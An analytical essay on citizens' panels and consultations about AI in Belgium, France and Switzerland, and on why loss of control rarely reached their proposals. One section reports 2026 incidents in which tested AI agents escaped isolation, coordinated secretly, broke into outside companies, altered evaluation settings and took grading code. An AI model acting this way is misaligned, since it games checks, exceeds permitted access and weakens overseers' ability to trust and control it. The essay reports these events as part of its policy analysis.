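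The claim about steering is well supported, but the Belgian report only partly supports the claim about the outcome. Members did want faster investment, looser rules for public funding of AI and a stronger European industry. Petit and Oleart also say that members paid little attention to social and environmental implications. But one of the report's messages is devoted to the environment, and it proposes a regulation to assess uses of AI and fine suppliers whose products fail. Members also called AI monopolies unsustainable and suggested exploring a universal basic income. Missions Publiques points out that they went further than the AI Act on deepfakes and on human involvement in decisions. In its press release *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union acknowledged some distance between citizens'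 concerns and the Act.

The organisers' intentions are harder to establish, because organisers who only wanted three constructive weekends might have made many of the same choices as organisers who wanted to help technology companies. It's also unclear whether the authorities ignored the result. FPS Foreign Affairs reports that the Belgian prime minister promised to take the message into account and that a senior Commission official called the report useful to the next Commission, but neither named a decision that would change.

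Petit and Oleart do not reject public deliberation, but they want panels to be connected to unions, parties and civil society. They object in part to the idea that a few dozen people chosen by lot can represent everyone else. Their criticism suggests one reason why loss of control did not come up, which is that a government that wants public support for AI development gains nothing by raising it. But the same government let panel members criticise its new law, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

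### More trust and less worry

Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end of the panel. These are some of the average answers, where 1 means complete disagreement and 5 complete agreement:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
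| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The organisers conclude that the panel became more positive about AI, and rightly warn that the figures apply only to its members. They do not publish how many people answered or how widely the answers varied.

Members' questionnaire answers changed most on employment. By the end, they firmly rejected the statement that AI threatens it, which is strange because in the same weeks they wrote of rising unemployment, lost pay and a "threat to many professions". Perhaps they thought governments could prevent these dangers. A falling score in the questionnaire does not mean that members no longer thought a risk worth writing about.

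Trust may have grown because members arrived with exaggerated fears and lost them as they learned more, which is the purpose of a mini-public. Or members may have heard too much about the benefits of AI and too little about the dangers. Either would raise trust and reduce worry, so it's impossible to tell from the averages which happened. Both could be true, because fifteen honest demonstrations can teach people a lot about AI and still mislead them about its risks if all 15 systems work.

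Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) quotes a computer science student who felt the weekends had improved his understanding of AI, and says participants received the information they needed for an "objective debate". Members' impressions do not settle whether that information was complete, because people who have heard only one side also feel they have learned something and can't easily notice what is missing.

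A comparison group would have helped explain why trust rose. In the experiments on extinction headlines, Hoes and Gilardi could measure the effect of each kind of headline because different people read different ones, but in Brussels everyone attended the same programme. The organisers could have given half the members a session with critics first, or tested factual knowledge to see whether trust rose most among those who had learned most. Even a questionnaire after each weekend would have shown whether opinions moved before or after the change of speakers. One member, Bart Depuydt, told The Brussels Times during the second weekend that optimism had already spread among the others. He had always been positive about AI, so he may have been quick to notice it, but his remark suggests that the new speakers in April were not the only cause.

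The questionnaire could also have asked about loss of control directly. The organisers say they took their questions on AI from a scale by Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, although the statements on trust and worry are not among its 20 items. One item on the scale is "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people", and 44 of the 99 British workers who tried it out in 2019 agreed. The published Belgian results do not include it. With this item, the organisers could have found out how many of the 60 arrived with this fear, and whether it had faded by April or persisted without appearing in the text.

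## The public consultation for the Paris AI Action Summit (2024)

The French consultation ran from mid-September to 4 November 2024, a few months after the Belgian panel. Anyone could submit a proposal on a website, whereas the Belgian panel's members had watched demonstrations and questioned experts before they wrote anything. The organisers passed the results to the working groups of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025 as a successor to the Bletchley summit.

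Participants did raise loss of control. The term appears in the published results as part of an idea that received 86% agreement, but not in that idea's title.

By July 2024, France had already "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control on which the Bletchley summit had concentrated, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. The consultation's question was "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?", which presupposes that AI will be in use. The organisers also said they wanted to prevent "inappropriate or abusive uses", a phrase that describes harm by people using AI rather than by AI acting on its own. Still, participants were free to object to AI altogether, and some did.

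### How the organisers sorted the proposals

Five bodies launched the consultation: the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the non-profit The Future Society, France's national digital council, and Make.org, which ran the platform. Their report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes each. The organisers validated 502 of the 575 proposals submitted. The online results page, which has the same title as the report, gives a total of 649 proposals and doesn't explain the difference.

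The participants were not a random sample. People aged 55 or over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population. The average proposal received about 240 votes, so chance alone could move its result by roughly six percentage points in either direction.

Participants voted for, against or neutral on each proposal, and could add labels such as "Realistic" or "Nonsense!". A proposal counted as consensual if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 60% were in favour and more than 15% against. The organisers set aside proposals with over 60% of votes against or over 40% neutral. They also dropped borderline cases, keeping consensual proposals only if more than 63% of votes were in favour, and controversial ones only if less than 55% were in favour and more than 20% against. They then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial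 ones.

These rules suit familiar subjects better than unfamiliar ones. Suppose 58% of voters agree that governments should prepare for AI systems that resist shutdown, 12% disagree, and 30% stay neutral because they don't know whether that could happen. The proposal would have almost five supporters for every opponent, but it would be left out of the results because it is neither consensual nor controversial. According to the report's counts, the 24 ideas contain 360 proposals. The other 142 validated proposals, more than a quarter of the total, belong to no idea, and some may have been about loss of control.

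### What participants proposed about control

Four of the published ideas involve controlling, limiting or stopping AI:

| Idea | Theme | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society | Governance and democracy | 34 | Popular, 86% agreement |
| Limit AI to specific uses and sectors | Impact on society | 27 | Popular |
| Limit the environmental impact of AI | Environment | 10 | Popular |
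| Stop the use of AI | Impact on society | 14 | Controversial |

The idea about monitoring AI contains more proposals than any other popular idea, and its 86% is the highest figure among the four popular ideas on governance. In their summary of it, the organisers first mention keeping AI under human control "to prevent abuses and potential loss of control". They then mention human oversight (AI should not interfere in human decisions) and control over one's own life (social contact and learning should stay human). They also quote a slogan, "control AI before it controls us", which could mean any of these.

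The summary merges all 34 proposals, so readers can't tell how many were about AI that people cannot correct or stop. The organisers put the combined idea together after the vote, so nobody voted on it as a whole. But a proposal needed more than 63% support to be included, so if any of the 34 warned of loss of control, a clear majority of those who voted on it agreed.

Another call to halt AI appears in the environmental theme. After suggestions about data centres and energy use, the summary mentions "halting the development of AI if it becomes too harmful", which presumably refers to environmental harm. None of the 24 ideas is to pause frontier AI because people might lose control of it.

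The results page lists two proposals for a complete ban on AI. One, on the grounds that people are already putting AI to perverse uses, had 49% in favour and 39% against. The other, on the grounds that AI is a nuisance that destroys jobs and creates misery, had 44% in favour and 38% against. A proposal to use AI to simplify all administrative procedures had less support than either, with 43% in favour and 43% against. The French organisers let people vote on these objections to AI, whereas moderators in the OpenAI exercise had removed a similar one because nobody could act on it. The reasons given for the bans were abuse and unemployment, however, so the votes are weak evidence of what participants thought about losing control of AI.

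### How control became oversight

A short expert commentary follows each theme in the report. The commentary on governance does not discuss losing control of AI, although the summary of that theme's most popular idea mentions it. The commentary covers disinformation, surveillance, bias and the EU's AI Act, and recommends keeping a "human in the loop". It quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for warning about loss of control, but the quotation is about democracy and human rights.

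Three days before the summit, the organisers presented the results at a public event in Paris. In *IA : la voie citoyenne*, the Conseil national du numérique's record of the event, Make.org's president, Axel Dauchez, says that most participants wanted AI to be a tool that serves human decisions rather than replacing them. His summary describes human oversight and may be a fair account of what most of the 34 proposals asked for, but it does not mention that loss of control had come up.

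Another speaker, Martine D., had been chosen by lot to join a commission on AI at France's economic, social and environmental council. After months of hearings, she concluded that AI is only a tool, with no intentions and no ability to act outside the limits people set. If she was right, loss of control is impossible. The record doesn't show who told her this, but a conscientious citizen could come away from an official learning programme in early 2025 believing it.

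A second French consultation on the same platform provides a rough check on whether the question made the difference, because this time the question mentioned risks. From June to October 2025, 33,922 people answered a question about how AI can improve the lives of the French while limiting the risks. According to *Dialogue national IA* (2025), 25 proposals to maintain human control averaged 78% support. The summary covers automated decisions in justice, social services and recruitment, and preserving free will and human skills, but not AI that escapes control. Proposals to ban or strictly limit AI averaged 45% in favour and 38% against, much as in 2024. Asking about risks evidently wasn't enough to get loss of control into the published results, though here too the organisers may have lost it when they grouped the proposals.

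### What the experts asked for

While the public voted, The Future Society consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. Its summary for a later conference lists five priorities for the summit: global governance, shared standards for safe AI, education, environmental sustainability, and uses of AI in the public interest. The proposed deliverables include international scientific cooperation on AI risks, a report card on whether companies keep their commitments, a task force on disruption to jobs, and a ranking of AI systems by environmental performance.

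The summary does not mention loss of control. The closest phrase is "clear thresholds for oversight", which could mean the level of capability at which a developer must stop and prove that a model is safe, or the level at which a hiring tool needs an audit. The summary is only one page long, so the omission is not evidence that none of the 200 raised loss of control. Dauchez's speech is not evidence that the public didn't raise it either.

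*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) describes a follow-up exercise in which the risk of losing control of AI is easier to find. On 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the summit, 61 participants proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed these proposals into ten options, which 44 civil society organisations, think tanks and academic institutions then ranked, giving ten points to their first choice, nine to their second, and so on.

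Legally binding "red lines" against "certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems" came first, with an average of 7.25 points. Independent audits followed with 6.52, and plans for managing AI crises with 5.98. AI for good causes such as health and climate came eighth, with 3.77. If every organisation ranked the red lines, their average position was between third and fourth, so they were a common priority, though some organisations ranked other options higher.

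The wording makes the result ambiguous, because an organisation that wanted to ban facial recognition could vote for a red line against high-risk AI without considering uncontrollable AI. Jeanmaire and colleagues suggest that an earlier statement by scientists, which proposed banning AI systems from replicating themselves or seeking power, probably contributed to the result, but they did not ask respondents about it.

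Lay people and experts therefore differed less than one might expect. Both wanted AI kept under control, and in both consultations the official summary was vaguer than some of the contributions behind it. Uncontrollable AI came top only when people were given a list to rank that already included it, and loss of control also does best in surveys that use this format. The experts proposed a legal measure, which the public's idea lacked. But the civil society organisations were asked about gaps in governance, days after a summit that had disappointed many of them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the setting.

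### "Science, not science fiction"

The summit's chief organiser was Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy on AI. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that she dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and that the scientists who had written the first *International AI Safety Report* for the summit were sidelined.

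Bouverot was sometimes more careful. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records her telling members of parliament that the more people understand and try out AI, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction. Few people would dispute that description of AI at the time. She also gave a practical reason for changing the subject, quoted in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*: "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks." That justifies covering opportunities too, but it doesn't justify leaving out one particular risk.

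*France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes side events that week in Paris that focused on loss of control, even as safety disappeared from the official documents. Some observers were glad that it had. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, welcomed the chance to "once and for all marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI".

Bouverot dismissed the risk months after the consultation closed, so her dismissal cannot explain what the public proposed. Participants also didn't seem to find the subject ridiculous, given the support for the idea that mentions it. The official view of the risk better explains the question they were asked and what happened to their answers.

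Someone who calls a risk science fiction may doubt that it is real, that the people who warn of it are honest, or that anyone can do anything about it. They may have several of these doubts at once, and answering one does not answer the others.

### Is the risk real?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the most thorough academic case for doubt, based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support. In some papers, loss of control depended on machines becoming conscious, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The papers seldom considered the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would depend on.

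This is a fair criticism of those papers, since an AI system can ignore an instruction without being conscious. But the review covers only papers in two academic databases as of September 2024, and Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that publications without peer review dominate the debate. Much of the experimental work on how models behave is published without peer review, often by AI companies and independent evaluators. The flaws in the academic papers are a reason to distrust those papers, but only a weak reason to think the danger is small.

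In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that the danger is small. They say AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. To do without humans, it would need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories. Each step towards one would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene, as would any decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues also compare fear of rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imaginable catastrophe.

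The objection to infinite losses is sound, but few arguments about loss of control depend on them. A one-in-fifty chance of a very large finite disaster justifies spending money on prevention. The argument about factories is about extinction, but people can lose control of an AI system long before it could survive without them. An agent that copies itself onto other people's servers uses electricity that somebody else already pays for. The checkpoints help only if people notice them and are willing to stop.

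### Are the messengers honest?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953, tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead draw attention to future catastrophes to make discrimination, deepfakes and other current harms look small, and to make it seem that only the companies building AI can manage it. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction in a speech, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

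The moratorium was not observed, which is awkward for those who signed, although a company that pauses alone may let its rivals take the lead. The rest of the evidence is mostly about timing. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives more likely saw that the story worked and used it.

Companies' behaviour in Paris is evidence against this theory. If talk of catastrophe was the industry's main defence, they should have been keen to keep it on the agenda. Yet CSIS reports that companies which had published safety frameworks, as they had promised at the previous summit, did not present them in Paris and talked about innovation and new products instead. One of the four people who wrote the essay against existential risk is a vice president at Google. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a Californian bill aimed at catastrophic risk, which would have required safety tests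 and made developers liable for harm. Some executives may well exaggerate the danger when it suits them, but others play it down for the same reason.

A company's warning that its product could escape control can be true even if it is made dishonestly. The company's motives matter a great deal when people have only its word to go on, but much less when independent researchers can test the product. The charge is a good reason for a citizens' panel to invite speakers who have no stake in an AI company, but not a reason to leave out the subject. In their experiments with alarming headlines, Hoes and Gilardi also did not find the distraction that Kayser-Bril describes among the public. Politicians may be easier to distract, but nobody has tested this.

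### Can anyone do anything about it?

Someone can believe the warnings and still think they are useless. Richards and colleagues point out that governments can pass only a limited number of laws each year, and that guessing how a superintelligent system might manipulate people gives regulators nothing to enact. They do support research into manipulative behaviour that emerges in AI unintentionally, so they object mainly to the priority given to the subject.

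The civil society ranking partly answers them. Red lines, independent audits, crisis plans and whistleblower protection are ordinary legal instruments that governments use in other fields, though no one knows whether they would be enough for a system much more capable than today's. In the public consultation, 28% marked the idea that included loss of control as "Realistic", against 22% for the idea of strengthening the law on AI. The results page does not define these percentages, so they are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that participants thought control was hopeless.

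### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI also disclosed, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*, that five agents had run commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

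Other companies had similar cases. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions, but judged the behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. CNN (August 2026) reported a break-in by a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported three break-ins by Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

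These incidents meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and the barriers meant to contain them failed. But people regained control, so the incidents look like "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. The agents had also been assigned hacking tasks, and Claude had been told that its targets weren't real, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an agent doing someone's accounts would break into anything. The episode on OpenAI's own computers is the most worrying, because the agents interfered with how people were checking them.

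The claim that AI agents can escape the limits people set for them, which Martine D. had ruled out 18 months earlier, can therefore no longer be called "speculative". The claim that people will one day permanently lose control of AI is still speculative, since no incident so far has come close to that. The break-ins make permanent loss of control more plausible because they show that several leading companies failed to contain their own systems, but they do not show how likely it is.

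The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, later treated the subject very differently from the organisers in Paris. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

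Burnham's call is evidence that a politician can now raise loss of control without expecting ridicule. It does not show how large the risk is, since a prime minister relies on the same experts as everyone else to judge that. Participants in the French consultation had asked for something similar two years earlier. Both demands leave open what anyone should do if a system does not respond to human control.

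## The citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland (2025)

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne. All had volunteered through a survey that included a question about how worried they were about AI becoming uncontrollable. The People's Panel and the Belgian panel may have left out loss of control because their members worried about it less than the people pollsters had interviewed. This explanation is less plausible for the Swiss assembly, because its members were among the people surveyed.

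EPFL's AI centre organised the assembly with researchers who study democratic innovation at the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in deliberation and sortition, designed and ran the process. The AI centre shared the cost with Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a Swiss foundation.

### What the survey respondents wanted

The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the survey results and the proposals. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 of the people contacted filled in the questionnaire. The organisers attribute the response rate of about 10% partly to short deadlines and partly to the subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI.

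Respondents rated their concern about six possible problems. The share who were very or extremely concerned was highest for hacking and other malicious uses (81%), followed by deepfakes and disinformation (77%) and loss of privacy (65%). The risk that AI systems may become too powerful or uncontrollable came fourth (63%), ahead of job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%).

Another question let respondents name at most two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and by our estimate about 40% chose preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI". We inferred this because the final report gives the results as shares of all the choices made. Data protection was chosen by 68% of respondents and received 36.4% of the choices, so every 100 respondents made about 187 choices. Preventing uncontrolled AI received 21.3% of the choices, or about 40 out of 187. This estimate relies on rounded figures, but *AI, good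 servant, bad master*, a news article from the EPFL AI Center about the results, gives the same percentage.

The same calculation works for the other options, and the last column compares them with the issues the assembly later chose:

| Priority | Share of choices | Approximate share of people | Place in the assembly's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | 68% | Part of the issue on responsible practices |
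| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | 41% | Issues on responsible practices and traceability |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | 40% | Measures against cybercrime only |
| Preventing unemployment, supporting workers | 9.1% | 17% | An issue of its own |
| Economic considerations | 6.2% | 12% | Research funding, under the role of the state |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | 10% | Part of the issue on access and education |

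Almost as many people said they were concerned about job losses as about uncontrollable AI, but when they had to choose priorities, fewer than half as many chose jobs as chose uncontrolled AI. If respondents had picked at random, about 31% would have chosen each option, so the 40% who chose uncontrolled AI partly reflects a real preference. That 40% can't be compared with the 6% of American voters who listed AI among their top two issues, because the Swiss were choosing only between aims for AI policy.

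Both questions combine two ideas, so they overstate concern about loss of control. A system can be "dangerous" because criminals use it, and "too powerful" might describe a system that gives its owner too much influence. But even if only half of the 40% were thinking of AI that people can't stop, they would still outnumber the 17% who chose jobs.

The organisers' executive summary gives the percentages for malicious use, deepfakes, privacy and job losses but leaves out the 63%. The news article also omits it, going from privacy at 65% to jobs at 59%. The final report's key message names data protection and the ethical framing of AI as priorities, but not the prevention of uncontrolled AI. Ethical guidelines ranked above it by only half a percentage point, or about seven choices out of some 1,370. The news article lists all three priorities. The organisers of the OpenAI exercise also left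 loss of control out of their main findings, although it had ranked fairly high.

### How the assembly narrowed its agenda

About a quarter of the respondents, 177 people, said they wanted to take part and were free on all four days. The organisers chose 40 of them in a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the region's population in age, sex and education, and to balance political views.

On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions, listened to speakers and suggested messages for the report's introduction. On the second day, they heard more speakers, then formulated issues in small groups and voted for the ones they preferred. By the end of that weekend, they had eight clusters of issues.

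Two weeks later, the groups had to choose the five most important of the eight issues and give their reasons. They could also propose merging closely related issues. Members merged some issues and no longer treated one as a separate theme, on the understanding that its elements could come up elsewhere. They then split into five groups, one for each remaining issue, and each group wrote one or two objectives. On the last day they turned the objectives into proposals, voted where they had to choose between them, and edited the text together on a large screen.

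| Issue | Proposals for society | Proposals for policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| The role of the state | Involve citizens and experts in carrying out a national strategy; strengthen research | Create a federal office for AI; fund research permanently |
| Access and education | Raise awareness of AI and help people who become dependent on it; hold local events | Set up pools of experts on training and prevention; fund sport, culture and social life |
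| Work | Protect workers and adapt training; reserve part of the funds of trade associations for retraining | Tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; support career changes |
| Traceability | Label work made by humans; let authors refuse the use of their work by AI | Recognise the label; strengthen copyright |
| Responsible practices | Teach data protection and scam prevention from childhood | Pass legislation and create an independent audit body; form a task force on cybercrime |

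The organisers count 20 proposals, although the final text numbers only 19, because the last issue has a single proposal for society.

None of them addresses AI systems that people cannot correct or stop. The independent audit body comes closest. Its inspectors could in principle test whether an AI system resists being shut down, but members wanted it to check "ethical compliance" and good practice, and they placed it under an issue about the people and organisations that use AI. The federal office could also work on loss of control if instructed to, but members asked it to define a strategy that respects human rights and Swiss values such as neutrality and democracy.

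The proposals don't mention human oversight either, although that is how worries about control usually appear in a final report. The Belgian panel devoted one of its nine messages to human oversight. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a short page presenting the project, describes the Swiss proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control". The proposals do centre on the first two, but members wrote about human control only in the preamble.

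### A good servant and a bad master

The preamble calls AI a "good servant, bad master". It says that members do not want AI to make decisions for them, and that they want limits on AI systems' ability to decide autonomously and "a relationship of control rather than dependence". It also warns that AI may be developing too fast for politics and asks the authorities to act without delay.

Most of this is about control over one's own life. The surrounding paragraphs call for everyone to remain free not to use AI, for young people to learn to use it in moderation, and for people to keep their human friends. The news article also presents the motto this way, as a warning against autonomous decisions that weaken individual choice or create dependency.

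The call to limit autonomy could mean more than requiring a person to approve each decision, which would leave the system's abilities as they are. Limiting what the system can decide by itself gives it fewer opportunities to do something nobody can undo, and so reduces the risk of losing control of it. The preamble doesn't specify which systems members had in mind or who should set the limit, so it is impossible to tell whether they meant this.

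The original French version of the report, EPFL AI Center's *Assemblée citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses a slightly harsher phrase for AI, "bonne esclave" (good slave). Members formally approved only the French text of the issues, objectives and proposals. The preamble summarizes remarks they made spontaneously at the end, so it is weaker evidence of what all 40 agreed on. Still, only the preamble retains anything like the survey's third priority, and it commits nobody to act.

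### How a topic disappears in stages

To reach the final list, a topic had to come up in a small group, make it into one of the eight clusters, be among the five issues kept, become an objective and then become a proposal. A topic with an 80% chance of passing each stage would have about a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵), compared with 77% for a topic with a 95% chance at each stage. A disadvantage too small to notice in any one session therefore becomes large by the last day.

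The stages in a real assembly aren't independent, because a topic that does well in one vote will probably do well in the next. Narrowing the list of topics also can't by itself explain why uncontrolled AI dropped off it and jobs did not, since both had to pass through the same stages. Something must have put uncontrolled AI at a disadvantage in at least one of them.

The final report does not name the eight clusters, so it is unclear at what stage uncontrolled AI dropped out. Perhaps no group proposed it as an issue. Members may instead have merged it into the role of the state or responsible practices, where the groups writing objectives then focused on other things. Or it may have been the theme they set aside as cross-cutting. That would fit a danger that affects schools, hospitals and workplaces, but it would also fit the environment, which didn't become an issue either.

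If nobody raised the risk of losing control of AI, it was most likely because nothing in the programme prompted them to. If members raised it and then dropped it, they probably found it less important or less workable than the alternatives. The groups had to give reasons for their choice of five, and we could learn from those notes which of the two happened. The members' rule that small-group discussions stay confidential protects what individuals said, but it wouldn't prevent the organisers from publishing the names of the eight clusters.

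### Chance and volunteers

An assembly of only 40 members can miss a common worry by chance. Suppose that each member had a 40% chance of considering uncontrolled AI a priority, independently of the others, and that the organisers divided the members at random into five groups of eight. The chance that fewer than half the members of a given group share this priority is about 59%. The chance that this happens in all five groups is 0.59 to the power of 5, or about 7%.

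That 7% comes entirely from assemblies with fewer than 16 people who have this priority. If 16 of the 40 had it, at least one group would have to include four or more of them, because three in each of the five groups makes only 15.

One talkative member can be enough to bring up a topic, and a topic that half the group supports may still go no further. But the calculation makes chance a weak explanation, provided the members resembled the survey respondents.

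They may not have. The 177 volunteers were only 2.5% of the people the organisers had written to, and people who give up two weekends to discuss AI probably differ from those who fill in a questionnaire. EPFL AI Center reports some of the differences:

| | All respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
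| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Vaud residents had the shortest journey because EPFL is in their canton. The weighted draw partly corrected all three differences, and on education it went past the respondents' figure. Members also voted regularly in Swiss referendums, and few were unemployed.

The organisers did not balance the assembly by members' opinions of AI, so volunteering could have changed the share who gave priority to preventing uncontrolled AI. If that share had been 25% among the members instead of 40%, the chance that none of the five groups had four such people would rise from 7% to about 55%, and bad luck would be a good explanation. But that would be a drop of 15 percentage points, and the largest difference in the table between respondents and volunteers is nine. Enthusiasts may be keener to spend a weekend on AI, but so may people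 who are frightened of it, so the share could also have risen.

The organisers could settle this without a new survey. They selected members using information from the questionnaire, so they should be able to count how many of the 40 had chosen uncontrolled AI as a priority.

### What the speakers covered

EPFL AI Center lists four speakers. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the centre, spoke on both days of the first weekend. His introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it requires, open models, and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the national parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. On the second day, Salathé spoke about the transition to AI with Olga Baranova of CH++, an organisation that wants Switzerland to shape technological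 change to secure its competitiveness and prosperity.

Loss of control is not among these subjects, and none of the four speakers works mainly on it. It may have come up under the topic of regulation or in answers to questions. Members did learn how AI works, a topic the Belgian organisers had deliberately left out.

Some proposals follow the talks closely. Members heard about Swiss initiatives and open models, then asked for permanent funding for EPFL, other universities and Apertus, an open Swiss language model. They heard about data security and asked for a task force on cybercrime. But none of the subjects listed for the talks explains the proposals to label human work, let authors refuse the use of their work, or fund scouts and theatre so that people keep meeting one another. Members evidently brought some topics with them, so the speakers' silence about losing control of AI doesn't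 fully explain why that worry, which many members probably also brought, led to no proposal.

People can propose a label or a local festival from their own experience. But to turn fear of uncontrollable AI into a proposal, they would need to know what anyone could do about it, and a speaker could have told them. The speakers' silence may therefore have mattered more for this topic than for others.

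### The organisers' interests

EPFL's AI centre organised the assembly, hosted it, helped pay for it and provided the speaker who introduced the subject. One of the assembly's proposals names EPFL as a recipient of public money and would also fund Apertus. In *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, Anchisi (2026) describes the team behind Apertus as researchers from EPFL, its sister university ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

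This is a conflict of interest, although it may not have changed the outcome. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies such as Google and OpenAI. People with those views might well recommend funding universities no matter who invited them.

This interest is harder to connect to the absence of loss of control. A university that builds an open model has something to lose if citizens demand strict limits on such models, but it could also seek funding to study how to control them. The AI centre also included uncontrollable AI in two of its survey questions, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to suppress the subject.

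The organisers' interests may have had more influence on what "control" came to mean. *Comment l’EPFL imagine l’intelligence artificielle de demain* (Lausanne Cités, September 2026) reported that EPFL researchers were urging the Swiss authorities to invest in AI infrastructure entirely under the country's control. The two politicians had spoken to the assembly about digital sovereignty, and Belgian members had used "losing control" to mean Europe's dependence on foreign products. A national model addresses the worry about dependence well, but people can lose control of a Swiss model too.

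### Proposals that a Swiss body can carry out

Every issue needed proposals for both society and policymakers. The organisers also asked the groups to write clear, operational objectives that could lead to concrete proposals. These requirements favour topics where the people a proposal addresses have the power to carry it out.

Switzerland can readily support workers who lose their jobs. It has unemployment insurance, its parliament can change the rules, and a worker in Geneva benefits even if France and Germany do nothing.

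Each of these steps is harder for loss of control. Foreign companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable models. A federal office in Bern can't order them to stop training a model and has no right to inspect their research computers. It could keep a dangerous system off the Swiss market, but an agent that escaped its developer could reach Swiss networks even if it had no Swiss customers. A national measure would therefore give limited protection unless the developers' home countries took similar steps. Proposals "for society" are harder still, because schools, libraries and sports clubs can help a teenager who depends on a chatbot but can do very little about a system its developer can't stop.

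This explanation has a weakness, because the assembly was not deterred from making other proposals that involved foreign companies. Members wanted to tax providers whose AI destroys jobs, and many of those providers would be foreign. They wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work, which would require companies in California to cooperate. They also asked for copyright protection under an international legal framework, and for their label to be used abroad.

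Taxes, copyright and labels are familiar instruments, and this may matter more than where a company is based. Comparable instruments exist for loss of control. Switzerland could require power companies and hospitals to show that they can operate without AI, make companies report incidents in which a system evades its operators, pay for research on shutting systems down safely, or offer to host negotiations on international limits. Hosting negotiations would suit the neutrality and diplomacy that the assembly's members had just listed among the values that should guide Swiss AI policy. The members had part of one day for objectives and another day for proposals, without a list of such measures to choose from. The civil society organisations that ranked such measures after the Paris summit were given a list and do this kind of work professionally.

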